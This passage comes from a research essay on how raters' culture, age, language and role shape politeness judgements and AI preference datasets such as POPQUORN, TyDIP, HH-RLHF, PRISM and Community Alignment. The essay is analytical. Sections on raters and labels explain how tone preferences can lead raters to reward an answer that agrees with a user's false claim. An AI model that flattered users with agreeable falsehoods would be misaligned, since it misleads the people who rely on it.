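where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the leftover variation that comes from raters' personal habits. Suppose that ρ is 0.1. With 50 ratings per person, the uncertainty becomes about 2.4 times as large as the regression reports. The differences between women and men and between White and Asian raters would then no longer be significant, while the education gap and the largest age differences would survive easily. At a ρ of 0.2, the factor rises to 3.3, and even the difference between Black and Asian raters falls just short of the usual threshold. Neither value is a measurement, but people often differ at least this much in how they use a rating scale.

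The age results suggest that individual raters strongly influenced the group scores. Raters aged 25 to 29 scored the e-mails 0.291 points higher than the youngest group did, but raters aged 30 to 34 scored them only 0.078 points higher. There is no obvious reason why standards of politeness would relax at 25, tighten at 30 and relax again at 45. The ten age groups averaged about 50 people each, so a few generous or severe raters could easily have moved a group's score. The youngest raters were probably stricter than most older raters, with no clear trend among the older groups.

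Some groups gave higher scores for both politeness and offensiveness, which makes it unclear what a higher score means. In another part of POPQUORN, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, again from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the comments 0.184 points more offensive than Asian raters did, and also scored the e-mails more polite. Raters aged 60 to 64 gave higher scores than the youngest group on both scales. If these groups were simply easier to please, they should have scored the comments less offensive. They may tend to choose higher numbers whatever the question, or they may notice both courtesy and insult more. Pei and Jurgens favour a cultural explanation and regard the racial differences in politeness ratings as valid judgements that other researchers would dismiss as disagreement.

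Compared with the youngest group, raters aged 25 to 29 rated the e-mails as more polite and the comments as less offensive, so a habit of choosing high numbers cannot explain all the differences in ratings.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with the comments' scores from an earlier project. White raters' averages correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at only about 0.4. They infer that White people probably gave most of the earlier ratings, but the gap could also come from the number of raters in each group. A sample that matches the US population contains many more White raters than Black or Asian ones, and an average of many ratings is less noisy than an average of one or two, so it would correlate better with almost any other set of scores.

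Even a real difference between groups' ratings may come from reading skill rather than different standards of politeness. In POPQUORN's separate reading test, people with graduate degrees did slightly better than those with a high-school education. If better readers notice a sharp tone in an e-mail that others miss, they will rate it as less polite even if their standards are no stricter.

### Predicting one person from a group

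The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *The ecological fallacy in annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023), a paper on raters, argues in its subtitle that modelling how people's labels vary goes beyond sociodemographic traits such as age, race and education.

In the POPQUORN data, these traits do little to predict how one person will rate an e-mail. Men and women gave roughly equal shares of the 25,000 ratings, and the regression's standard error for the gender difference is 0.014. These figures imply that a single rating typically differs from the regression's prediction by about one point on the five-point scale, even after accounting for the e-mail and the rater's background.

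When a Black man in his early fifties with a high-school education and a young Asian woman with a graduate degree rate the same e-mail, his predicted politeness score is 0.67 points higher than hers. With a scatter of one point around each prediction, the man would give the higher score in about two-thirds of such pairs and the woman in the other third, counting ties as half. If the two people differed only in that one had a college degree and the other had a high-school education, the one without the degree would give the higher score in about 54 pairs out of 100, close to the 50 expected by chance.

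These estimates are rough, but more careful ones probably would not change the conclusion. A company that hired many more raters in their fifties might slightly raise the average politeness score of its data, but it could not assume that a particular rater in his fifties would tolerate blunt answers. It would learn far more about his tolerance by having him rate a few blunt e-mails than by asking his age.

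### A computer tutor in two countries

POPQUORN covers only people in the United States, so comparisons between countries have to come from other studies. The closest early precedent for rating an AI assistant is *Cross-Cultural Evaluation of Politeness in Tactics for Pedagogical Agents* (Johnson, Mayer and colleagues, 2005). It compared how 47 American students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and 83 German students at Augsburg University rated messages from an imaginary computer tutor.

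The researchers took eight ways of giving advice from a human tutor's speech, ranging from direct commands to questions. They wrote two messages for each, one about pressing the ENTER key and one about solving an equation with the quadratic formula. Students rated all 16 messages from 1 to 7 on two scales, based on Brown and Levinson's two kinds of face. One scale measured how respectful each message was of the user's choices, and the other measured how collaborative it felt.

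The two countries' average ratings were very similar. Across the 16 messages, they correlated at 0.893 for respect and 0.926 for working together. The overall averages for respect were also close, at 3.57 in the United States and 3.45 in Germany. Both countries rated "Click the ENTER button" the least respectful message, with averages of 1.75 in the United States and 1.42 in Germany, and "Do you want to click the ENTER button?" the most respectful, with 5.85 and 5.49.

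The German students gave the direct command a slightly lower score than the Americans did, which is surprising because other research that Johnson and colleagues cite found that Germans tend to speak more directly than English speakers. People who speak more bluntly may not judge bluntness more kindly. The German students also saw only a list of isolated messages, and most people can tell that a command is less polite than a question.

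The largest disagreement was about "Let's click the ENTER button", which Americans rated 3.34 for respect and Germans 1.93. Johnson and colleagues explain that the German translation, "Drücken wir die ENTER Taste", sounds patronising, like an English-speaking adult telling a child "let's go to bed now". Both groups still rated it highest of the ENTER messages for working together. A phrase can seem both friendly and condescending, and translation can change which impression is stronger. Readers might similarly take "Many of us learned this at school" as a friendly reference to shared experience or as condescension.

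German speakers must also choose between two words for "you", the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*. The researchers gave 46 students a questionnaire that used one form and 37 students a version that used the other, and the choice made no significant difference. They suggest that the students imagined a situation in which the form they saw was appropriate. Responses did differ within one nationality, as Americans who were experienced computer users were more tolerant of impolite messages than American novices were.

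This experience effect suggests that people's opinions of how polite a machine is may change as they get used to it. Most of the students had presumably never used the tutor whose messages they rated, and they rated them before people could chat with a computer about a worksheet. Their ratings may not match what people today expect from an assistant they use every day. The messages also gave the student instructions on what to do next, and none pointed out a mistake he had made.

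### Nine languages and second-language raters

In *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) went well beyond two Western countries, collecting politeness ratings of requests in nine languages: Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian. They took 500 requests in each language from Wikipedia pages where editors talk to each other, and three people rated each request. All the raters also spoke English and rated some English requests.

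The average correlation between two raters was 0.46 when they rated text in their own language and 0.36 when they rated text in English, their second language. The gap was widest for Korean speakers, at 0.60 in Korean and 0.34 in English. Srinivasan and Choi write that agreement was higher in the raters' own language for all nine groups, but in their table Tamil speakers agreed less in Tamil (0.33) than in English (0.38).

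People may read politeness less precisely in a foreign language, because much of it depends on small choices of wording that learners notice late or never. If so, second-language speakers who rate English answers would disagree more about politeness, even if their standards match those of native speakers.

Two features of the study make the gap harder to interpret. The English requests were different texts from the others and may have been harder to judge. The researchers had also tested candidates on requests in the candidates' own language and rejected people whose scores were far from a computer model's predictions. Because the remaining raters had been selected for agreeing with the same model, they were more likely to agree with each other, but only in their own language.

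That selection also affects what the study can show about culture, because the model had learned politeness from English ratings. Candidates whose sense of politeness differed sharply from the English pattern were more likely to fail the test, although it used only requests that the model rated as very polite or very impolite. Between 7 and 11 of the 15 candidates in each language passed both this test and a translation test. If cultures disagree about some strongly worded requests, the study may have excluded the people whose ratings would have shown it.

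The English requests already had politeness scores from an earlier dataset, the Stanford Politeness Corpus, so Srinivasan and Choi could check how closely each group's ratings matched them. The correlations ranged from 0.40 for Spanish speakers to 0.52 for French speakers, with Korean speakers at 0.45 and Vietnamese speakers at 0.46. Speakers of Asian languages were not consistently further from the existing scores than speakers of European languages.

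Srinivasan and Choi adjusted each person's scores to average zero, so that severe and generous raters would count equally. This is sensible for training software, but it also removes any general difference in strictness between Hungarians and Koreans, so the study cannot show whether some groups are stricter overall than others.

A later part of the study bears on whether better wording can make an unwelcome message polite. The researchers used a computer model to predict the politeness of sentences from a question-and-answer site, each in an informal and a formal version. In English, the model classified both versions the same way, as polite or impolite, in 81% of cases. The formal version often scored somewhat higher, but usually not enough to change the classification. Srinivasan and Choi take this as a sign that politeness depends partly on what a message is about. However, formality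 is only one aspect of wording, and making a correction more formal doesn't necessarily make it gentler.

### Wikipedia editors in four languages

*Comparing Styles across Languages* (Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues, 2023) kept the differences in strictness that *TyDIP* removed. It used 22,800 short passages from Wikipedia discussions, divided equally among English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Three native speakers rated each passage, and the researchers converted the ratings to numbers from −2 (rude) to 2 (polite).

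The average politeness ratings were 0.035 for English, 0.053 for Spanish, 0.332 for Japanese and −0.123 for Chinese. Each group read passages in its own language, so the Japanese passages may have been more polite, and the averages don't establish that Japanese raters are generous or Chinese raters severe. Havaldar and colleagues used only discussions of articles that exist in all four languages, which keeps the topics similar but doesn't control for how politely the editors wrote.

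Raters appeared to agree even less often than in POPQUORN. Their agreement averaged 0.186 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, this measure ignores how far apart two ratings are, so "polite" and "slightly polite" count as just as much of a disagreement as "polite" and "rude". Kappa was similar in every language, from 0.162 in Japanese to 0.206 in Chinese, so raters disagreed a good deal even with people who shared their native language.

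The researchers trained a language model on each set of ratings and measured which words and types of sentence raised or lowered the politeness it predicted. Thanks and apologies raised it in all four languages. "Please" raised it strongly in Japanese, but not in the other three. In *TyDIP*, by contrast, requests that contained "please" were more polite on average in every language except Spanish. The results probably differ because *TyDIP* contains only requests that end in a question, while Havaldar and colleagues included commands, where "please" can sound impatient. English raters scored one such command, "This has been debated to death; please read the archives", as quite rude.

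In the models trained on these ratings, yes-or-no questions such as "Are you sure the wall is visible from there?" counted as polite in English but mildly rude in the other languages, particularly Chinese. One passage asked whether it was necessary to add so many pictures to a section, and Chinese raters judged it "slightly rude". A group of words that in English includes "great" and "interesting" made passages seem more polite in English, Spanish and Japanese, but slightly rude in Chinese. A correction that opens with a compliment and then asks a tactful question could therefore seem rude to a Chinese reader.

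Several steps behind that conclusion could have introduced errors. The models' predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.65, so they missed much of what influenced the raters. The researchers machine-translated the passages into English and identified sentence types with an English-language program, which may have misclassified some Chinese questions. Questions on Chinese Wikipedia pages may also express annoyance more often, in which case raters would be reacting to the annoyance rather than the question form.

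Translating texts so that every group can rate the same ones can change how polite they are. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that machine translation moves politeness towards the middle of the scale. They used computer models to score politeness from 0 to 1. Scores for Japanese passages by native speakers had a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.09 for passages translated from English. Chinese and Spanish translations also varied less in politeness than native text. The systems they tested, such as GPT-4 and Google Translate, may have improved since.

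If a company translated a blunt correction and a gentle one into Japanese, both translations might be fairly neutral. If Japanese raters then scored them almost equally, the company might wrongly conclude that Japanese people don't mind bluntness.

### The same words in Britain and America

Comparing two countries that share a language avoids translation, though the same word can still mean different things in each. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, studied how British and American people understand "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". In their first experiment, 23 people from the UK and 26 from the US read short scenes in which someone made a remark such as "You've been very helpful", then judged how helpful, boring or difficult the speaker found the person or thing described.

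The British participants took "very" as stronger than the Americans did. They also took "quite" as weaker, but only in negative descriptions such as "boring" and "difficult". If an assistant calls the teacher's claim "quite misleading", an American may read a firm correction where a British reader sees a mild one.

Machino and colleagues tested in two ways whether politeness explains this difference, since British readers could be discounting "quite" as a courtesy. First, they had a narrator describe the same scenes, so that no character had a reason to be tactful. The difference over "quite" remained, but the one over "very" disappeared. They then asked 40 other people from both countries to rate how polite each remark was. The two countries' ratings were highly correlated, and the remaining differences between them did not explain the differences in meaning.

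The researchers also built a mathematical model of a listener who works out what a speaker means by assuming the speaker wants to be informative, kind and brief. In the version that fitted best, British and American listeners could differ in the literal meanings they gave the words, how informative they expected speakers to be, and how much effort they thought an extra word took. Removing kindness from the model barely affected the fit.

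Machino and colleagues warn that their politeness ratings may have measured kindness poorly, and that treating each country as having one set of manners may have hidden differences within it. Their samples were also too small to rule out modest differences between the countries. Still, the study shows how raters with similar ideas of politeness could disagree about a correction. A British rater and an American one might both dislike harsh corrections but disagree about how harsh a particular sentence is.

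### When the message is a correction

None of these studies measured how raters react when an AI tells a user that he has a fact wrong. The German and American students rated a machine, but it only gave instructions. The Wikipedia passages include many arguments about facts, but those arguments are between people. The POPQUORN raters imagined receiving an e-mail from a colleague, whereas someone who rates an assistant usually reads its answer to another person and can also see that person's message.

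Nearly all of them also scored politeness by itself, so their ratings do not show how they would weigh it against accuracy.

For *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi told raters to consider content as well as style, and explained that a request is less polite if it assumes that the other editor made a mistake or broke the rules on purpose. Raters who followed this advice would have marked down even a kindly worded correction. Their scores therefore partly reflect the researchers' view that pointing out a mistake is impolite, and cannot show whether Koreans or Hungarians would have thought so without being told.

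Havaldar and colleagues introduce their work with an example in which someone thanks another editor, asks "do you really think spiders are insects?" and requests that he please stop editing as soon as possible. A language model trained on their ratings labelled the English version polite and a direct Chinese translation rude. When the researchers asked a bilingual speaker why, she mentioned only the demand to stop editing, which she said sounded more aggressive in Chinese, where people do not usually give a stranger such harsh instructions.

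## Who rates AI answers, and on whose behalf

POPQUORN's raters scored e-mails for research on politeness. Other pools of raters make the choices that shape AI assistants, and a few papers describe these pools in enough detail to compare them. The pools differ in where the raters live, which language they work in, and whether they judge answers to their own questions or to other people's.

### Contractors and crowdworkers

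OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. It found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about one person came from each of seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. This mix is not surprising, because crowdworkers who label data for AI come disproportionately from the Global South, as Davani, Díaz and colleagues note in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*.

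More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so many of the contractors were probably judging tone in a second language. Srinivasan and Choi's raters agreed less about politeness when they judged it in a second language.

OpenAI also chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own rankings. Someone with a very different idea of a good answer was less likely to get the job, which could have removed some cultural differences before training began. But the effect may have been small. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second, unscreened group from the same two companies, and its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group.

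The mix of nationalities among OpenAI's raters changed within two years. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 21 raters from an earlier project, who were more likely to be White and American than the later raters. If nationality affects what raters find rude, an assistant's manners could change between projects without anyone at the company intending it.

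Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recruited raters mostly in the United States for its HH-RLHF dataset. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used freelancers from Upwork and US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They also tried international workers, and spot checks suggested that the quality of their work was considerably lower, but they did not study this systematically.

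Their survey reached 115 general workers and 28 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks. 82% of the general workers and 68% of the select workers were White. Only two of the 143 people were Hispanic, although nearly a fifth of the US population is. None of the select workers was over 55.

A list of raters' nationalities or ethnicities can still mislead, because some raters work far more than others. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) hired 56 contractors for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web, and the five busiest provided about half of the data. In such a pool, one prolific rater who hates blunt answers could affect the data more than the nationality of twenty others.

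### Volunteers and recruited samples

Chatbot Arena is a public website that relies on volunteers to rate AI answers. A visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million.

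Arena uses the votes to rank models, so developers who want a high rank have a reason to build assistants that Arena's visitors like, even if they don't train on the votes. Chiang and colleagues describe the user base as diverse and report that its votes agreed well with those of experts. But the voters are volunteers, and people who volunteer to compare chatbots probably know more about them than most users do, so a large number of votes doesn't make the voters representative.

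*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) recruited people more deliberately. It hired 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, who held 8,011 conversations with language models. The participants, recruited through Prolific, came from 75 countries and included samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

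Before chatting, each participant described their values and wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave. They then scored answers from several models, and the model with the highest score answered for the rest of the conversation. Each score is linked to a pseudonymous profile, so researchers can in principle compare groups of raters.

The comparison is difficult because PRISM's participants rated only their own conversations (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*). If Mexican participants gave contradictions lower scores than British participants did, they might dislike contradiction more, or the models might have contradicted them more harshly or about more personal subjects. The subjects probably varied widely, because Kirk and colleagues sought conversations about values and controversial topics.

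### Community Alignment

Raters can only choose among the answers they see, a separate problem that Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta address in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If a model writes only secular answers, the raters' choices can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

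A survey of 15,000 people, run through the polling company YouGov, measured how much people's preferences vary. It used nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, with four possible answers to each. Three were hand-picked to represent opposite values and a balance between them, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. Participants read everything in a language of their country.

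Most of the requests tested two contrasts from research on values around the world. One is between traditional values, such as religion, and secular ones. The other is between "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, and "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. In all five countries, the most common preference was close to balanced, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations. So knowing that a rater is Italian or Indian doesn't help much in predicting which answer they will choose.

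Some of that spread must be due to chance. Each participant saw about 14 requests on the two contrasts, or about seven on each if they were equally common. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three hand-picked answers, about a quarter of people would have scored at least 0.2 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. The survey also varied the values expressed in the answers, not their politeness, so it doesn't show that people within a country differ as much over blunt corrections.

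The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less than the participants. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values, and their range included only 41% of the participants' scores. When the researchers asked a model for four answers separately, which is the usual method, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer on average. When they asked for all four at once and told the model to make them represent diverse values, that share rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

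They then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset with a separate group of raters. A labelling platform hired 3,603 people from the same five countries, who earned $28 to $90 an hour and made 233,319 choices. In the first turn of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately varied answers and an ordinary one from Llama. The text was not in English in 66% of the comparisons, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in HH-RLHF. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare raters on the same material. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so researchers could look for answers that raters rejected for their tone.

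The method could help in a study of contradiction, but probably only with different instructions. If a model always corrects the teacher gently, four answers drawn separately will all be gentle, and a rater who prefers bluntness will have no blunt answer to choose. Asking for diverse values might produce one answer that stresses accuracy and another that stresses the pupils' sense of wonder, both in the same friendly tone. A researcher studying politeness would have to ask for answers that differ in directness.

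### Preferences without raters

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object that over 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United Kingdom or the United States and more than 65% were white. Their own dataset covers 20 countries and has about 500,000 preference pairs, but no person chose any of the preferred answers. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, in which 156,658 people in 92 countries answered questions about subjects such as family, work and religion. From each of the 20 countries, they took 100 respondents who matched the country's mix of sex, age and education.

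Language models then turned the survey replies into pairs of answers. A model received a respondent's demographic profile and their replies to a group of related questions. It wrote a request that this person might make, an answer that fitted their views and an answer that did not. Another step lengthened both answers so that they sounded like an assistant's.

The generated pairs seem to have kept much of the difference between countries. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time when given the survey replies and 78% when given the generated pairs, compared with 20% for random guessing.

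However, the pairs are a weak guide to manners. The researchers kept only questions about what people ought to do, not how the world is, so the pairs offer little evidence about correcting factual errors. The models wrote everything in English, and the survey replies contained no information about how respondents like to be told they are wrong. Any tact in a "Japanese" answer therefore comes from the models' default style or their portrayal of Japanese people.

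Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan to judge the finished models. The evaluators chose the answer they considered more typical of values in their country, not the one they preferred, so a Brazilian could choose an answer as typically Brazilian and still dislike it.

### What the public can learn about raters

The detailed accounts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters cover people who worked on models that both companies have long since replaced. These accounts are poor evidence of who rates today's assistants, since OpenAI's rater pool changed even between 2020 and 2022.

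Meta's 2026 paper reports the number of raters and their countries, languages and pay, but only for a public research dataset. The raters who train Meta's own products may be different people. The paper also compares what earlier datasets reveal about their raters. HH-RLHF doesn't link choices to individual raters, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether, say, older raters more often rejected answers that contradicted them. Zhang and colleagues list 115 raters for HH-RLHF, but that figure includes only the general workers who answered Anthropic's survey and leaves out the 28 select workers.

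Saakyan and colleagues searched for datasets on AI and online content safety that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. They found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets qualified. Even when researchers report a country, it may be the country of birth, residence or nationality. A Korean student in Texas, for example, would be counted as Korean by birth and nationality but as American by residence.

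### Whose request the rater judges

Raters also differ in their relationship to the person who asks for help.

| Pool | Who wrote the request | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly OpenAI's customers, sometimes a contractor | The order of four to nine answers |
| HH-RLHF | The rater | The more helpful of two answers (or the more harmful, in a separate part) |
| Chatbot Arena | The voter | One of two answers, a tie, or both bad |
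| PRISM | The rater | A score for each answer |
| Community Alignment | The researchers for some opening prompts, otherwise the rater | The best of four answers |
| PLURAL | A language model | Nothing, because a model writes both answers to fit a survey reply |

None of these datasets includes ratings of the same correction by people in different roles, so whether a person's role changes how rude a correction feels has been argued but not yet measured.

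An Arena voter who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is in the teacher's position. A correction threatens his own face, and an answer that agrees with him also looks accurate, so he has two reasons to vote for it. But some visitors plant a false claim to test whether a model will correct it, and they will be pleased to read "That is wrong."

Anthropic paid workers to write their own requests. A worker who poses as a teacher with a worksheet loses no face when the assistant corrects the teacher. He also knows the teacher's claim is false, because he made it up. He should therefore be more willing than a real teacher to reward an answer that contradicts him. But a worker who asks about his own marriage or dog is in much the same position as any other user.

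The InstructGPT contractors mostly rated answers on behalf of users they didn't know, and Ouyang and colleagues admit that a rater might misread what the user had wanted. Cultural differences may matter most in this role, because raters have little except their own standards to guide them.

In HH-RLHF, the conversation continues from the answer the rater chose, and in PRISM it continues with the chosen model. A rater who chooses a blunt correction must therefore keep talking to an assistant that has just snubbed them. Raters who only rank finished answers don't have this reason to avoid blunt corrections.

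Community Alignment could support a rough test of these ideas, because its raters judged answers both to the researchers' prompts and to their own. Any difference in the ratings could still come from the prompts' topics. To rule that out, an experiment would have to give people in each role the same false claim and the same correction.

### Instructions on tone and correction

Companies can reduce the influence of raters' personal manners by telling raters what to value. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic told workers that the AI should always be "polite" and "friendly", and that it should help as a friend or an expert would, but otherwise largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful. Friends and experts correct people differently, and the Korean and Chinese students in Chen and Wang's study disagreed on how direct to be even with a friend.

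Anthropic did ask for contradiction in one case. A message to the select workers suggested asking nonsense questions, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, so that the model would learn to reply, "You shouldn't include machine screws in pasta!" Brown and Levinson would class this as a bald contradiction, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone because nobody's pride depends on the claim, whereas the teacher has been repeating his to pupils for years. The longer examples in Anthropic's instructions, about flight prices and introducing a dog to a cat, don't involve correcting a sincere belief either.

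Anthropic also warned workers not to reward false statements. However, Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Workers notice a rude tone as they read, but they have to look up whether a claim is true. Those who skip that step will give tone more weight than Anthropic intended.

OpenAI's published instructions are clearer about false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, not say it is unclear. But these instructions were for the models' final evaluation, where truth generally came before helpfulness. When contractors rated the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. A contractor could reasonably have decided that the teacher wanted a tidy worksheet and that the answer that agreed with him gave him one.

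For borderline cases in the evaluation, OpenAI suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Raters then judge the answer from the user's position, but as customers. People who expect shop staff to be deferential might mark down a blunt correction that they would accept from a colleague, and that expectation probably varies between countries.

Cases where raters struggle to choose may also be missing from the data. Anthropic told workers to choose a button near the middle when both answers had serious problems, and Bai and colleagues then discarded the weakest preferences. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. If raters can't decide between an accurate but rude answer and a pleasant but false one, the company may learn nothing from them about the choice that matters most here.

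### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, but whose standards of politeness do the models reproduce? Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested this on four sets of human ratings, including POPQUORN's politeness scores for e-mails. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each rated every e-mail three times, with a differently worded prompt each time. The researchers counted how often a model gave exactly the same score as each human rater.

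On politeness, the models tended to agree more with White raters and college graduates and less with men, though some of these differences were not statistically significant. All were small, and across the four datasets the estimated probabilities of agreeing with a given group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The models agreed more with White raters on politeness and offensiveness but less on one of the toxicity datasets, so they did not consistently favour one group.

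Human raters' disagreement about a text was a far better predictor of a model's agreement with them than their demographics were. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly automatic, because a single score can't match everyone when raters give different scores.

The result is reassuring, but the method could have missed differences that matter for politeness:

- The researchers did not examine age, which accounted for the largest differences in Pei and Jurgens's analysis of the same e-mails.
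- They combined all non-White raters, so the opposite tendencies of POPQUORN's Black and Asian raters could cancel out.
- They counted only exact matches. A model that scored e-mails too high for one group and too low for another could agree with both equally often.

The study also covered only English text.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models can predict the judgements of particular cultural groups. They divided countries into four groups by the same contrasts in values that Meta's researchers used, and asked models whether each group would consider a text unsafe. They fine-tuned two models for the task and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On two datasets, the models did better than a rule that called every text unsafe, but they did not do so consistently on the only dataset with ratings from all four groups.

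The two studies are compatible, because a model can show little bias towards any group and still be unable to predict what a particular group would think. Judging safety is also different from judging politeness, and larger models may do better than the fairly small ones tested. Still, a company that replaces its Filipino or Brazilian raters with a model told to answer as they would has no good reason yet to expect the model to make the same choices.

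## How the mix of raters changes a training label

A training label is the mark that shows which of two answers a rater preferred. Groups of raters can differ a great deal in how they score text without changing a single label, while a less visible difference can reverse many labels. A simple formula separates the two cases:

rating = q + l − k × b

Here q is the quality of the answer and b is how blunt it is. The rater's leniency, l, is their tendency to score everything higher than other people do, and k is how much bluntness lowers their score.

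In the earlier example of the schoolteacher's worksheet, suppose raters use a five-point scale. With invented numbers, the blunt correction about the Great Wall scores 4 for quality and 1 for bluntness. The agreeing answer scores 3 for quality, because it is false, and 0 for bluntness.

| Rater | Leniency (l) | Sensitivity (k) | Blunt correction | Agreeing answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
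| Anna | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Correction |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Correction |
| Chloe | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Agreeing answer |

Ben scores both answers a point higher than Anna does, but they make the same choice. When one person compares two answers, leniency raises both scores equally and cancels out, so the difference between the scores is

(q₁ − q₂) − k × (b₁ − b₂)

The correction is one point better and one point blunter than the agreeing answer, so a rater chooses it if k is below 1. Chloe's k is 1.5, so she chooses the agreeing answer, even though she gives the correction the same score as Anna.

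If k is higher on average in one group than in another, the data contain a group-by-directness interaction, meaning that one group marks an answer down more for bluntness than the other does. This kind of difference remains when raters compare two answers. Pei and Jurgens did not test for it in POPQUORN.

The formula assumes that all raters agree about quality, but some may believe the claim about the wall or care less about accuracy. It also has no term for raters who dislike any contradiction and would mark down even the gentle correction.

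### When leniency does matter

A rater's leniency can change a label when different people score different answers. Suppose a company shows Anna only the blunt correction and Ben only the agreeing answer, then treats the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Anna gives 3.5 and Ben gives 4, so the company records a preference for the false answer, although both raters would have chosen the correction.

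Lenient and severe raters roughly balance out if a company assigns answers at random and collects many scores for each, but not if one office scores most of one model's answers and another office scores most of its rival's. A fixed cutoff causes a similar problem. If the company keeps every answer that scores at least 4 as a good example, it will keep the blunt correction when Ben scores it and discard it when Anna does.

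Groups from different countries can use rating scales differently enough to matter. For *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Spanio, Zampini and colleagues asked 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy to listen to short AI-generated music clips meant to suggest a taste. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well twelve words, such as "sweet", "sad" and "cold", described each clip. The Japanese participants' average rating was 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They chose 1 or 5 26% of the time, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy.

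The researchers then adjusted each rating for the participant's own average and spread. This necessarily removed the overall difference between countries, because the adjustment gives everyone the same average. But people in the three countries still matched words to clips differently, and this difference was about as strong as before. Rough, dissonant clips sounded mostly sour to the Italians and Japanese but bitter to the Argentines. Correcting for personal habits therefore removed the difference in scale use but not the interaction. The Japanese participants were also much younger than the Argentines (27 against 42 on average), so the habits may not be purely national.

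Some scale habits are harder to remove because they affect only part of the scale. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026), Chinese and English-language participants rated technology that behaved empathetically about the same, but Chinese participants rated technology that did not much higher than English-language participants did. Earlier research may explain this difference, as it found that Chinese respondents use the rejecting end of a scale less than British respondents do, with no difference at the approving end. The two samples also came through different recruitment channels, so the study cannot separate scale habits from recruitment or culture.

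When raters score corrections, this habit could look like tolerance of bluntness. A British rater might give the gentle correction 5 and the blunt one 1, while a Chinese rater might give them 5 and 2. Both would still choose the gentle correction if they had to pick.

The way people use rating scales can also distort tests of the finished model. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares language models' survey answers with those of people across Europe. Some social groups choose the ends of the scale more often than others, so a model that answers at random will on average seem further from those groups' values, even though its answers reflect no values.

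Asking raters to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one avoids most of these problems, but they may not choose the answer they would have scored higher. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scores and rankings were inconsistent for some pairs of answers. In some of its examples, people who scored answers one at a time explained a low score by a single fault, while people who ranked two answers described the differences between them in more detail. A rater who sees only the blunt correction might therefore focus on its rudeness, but notice the other answer's false claim when comparing the two.

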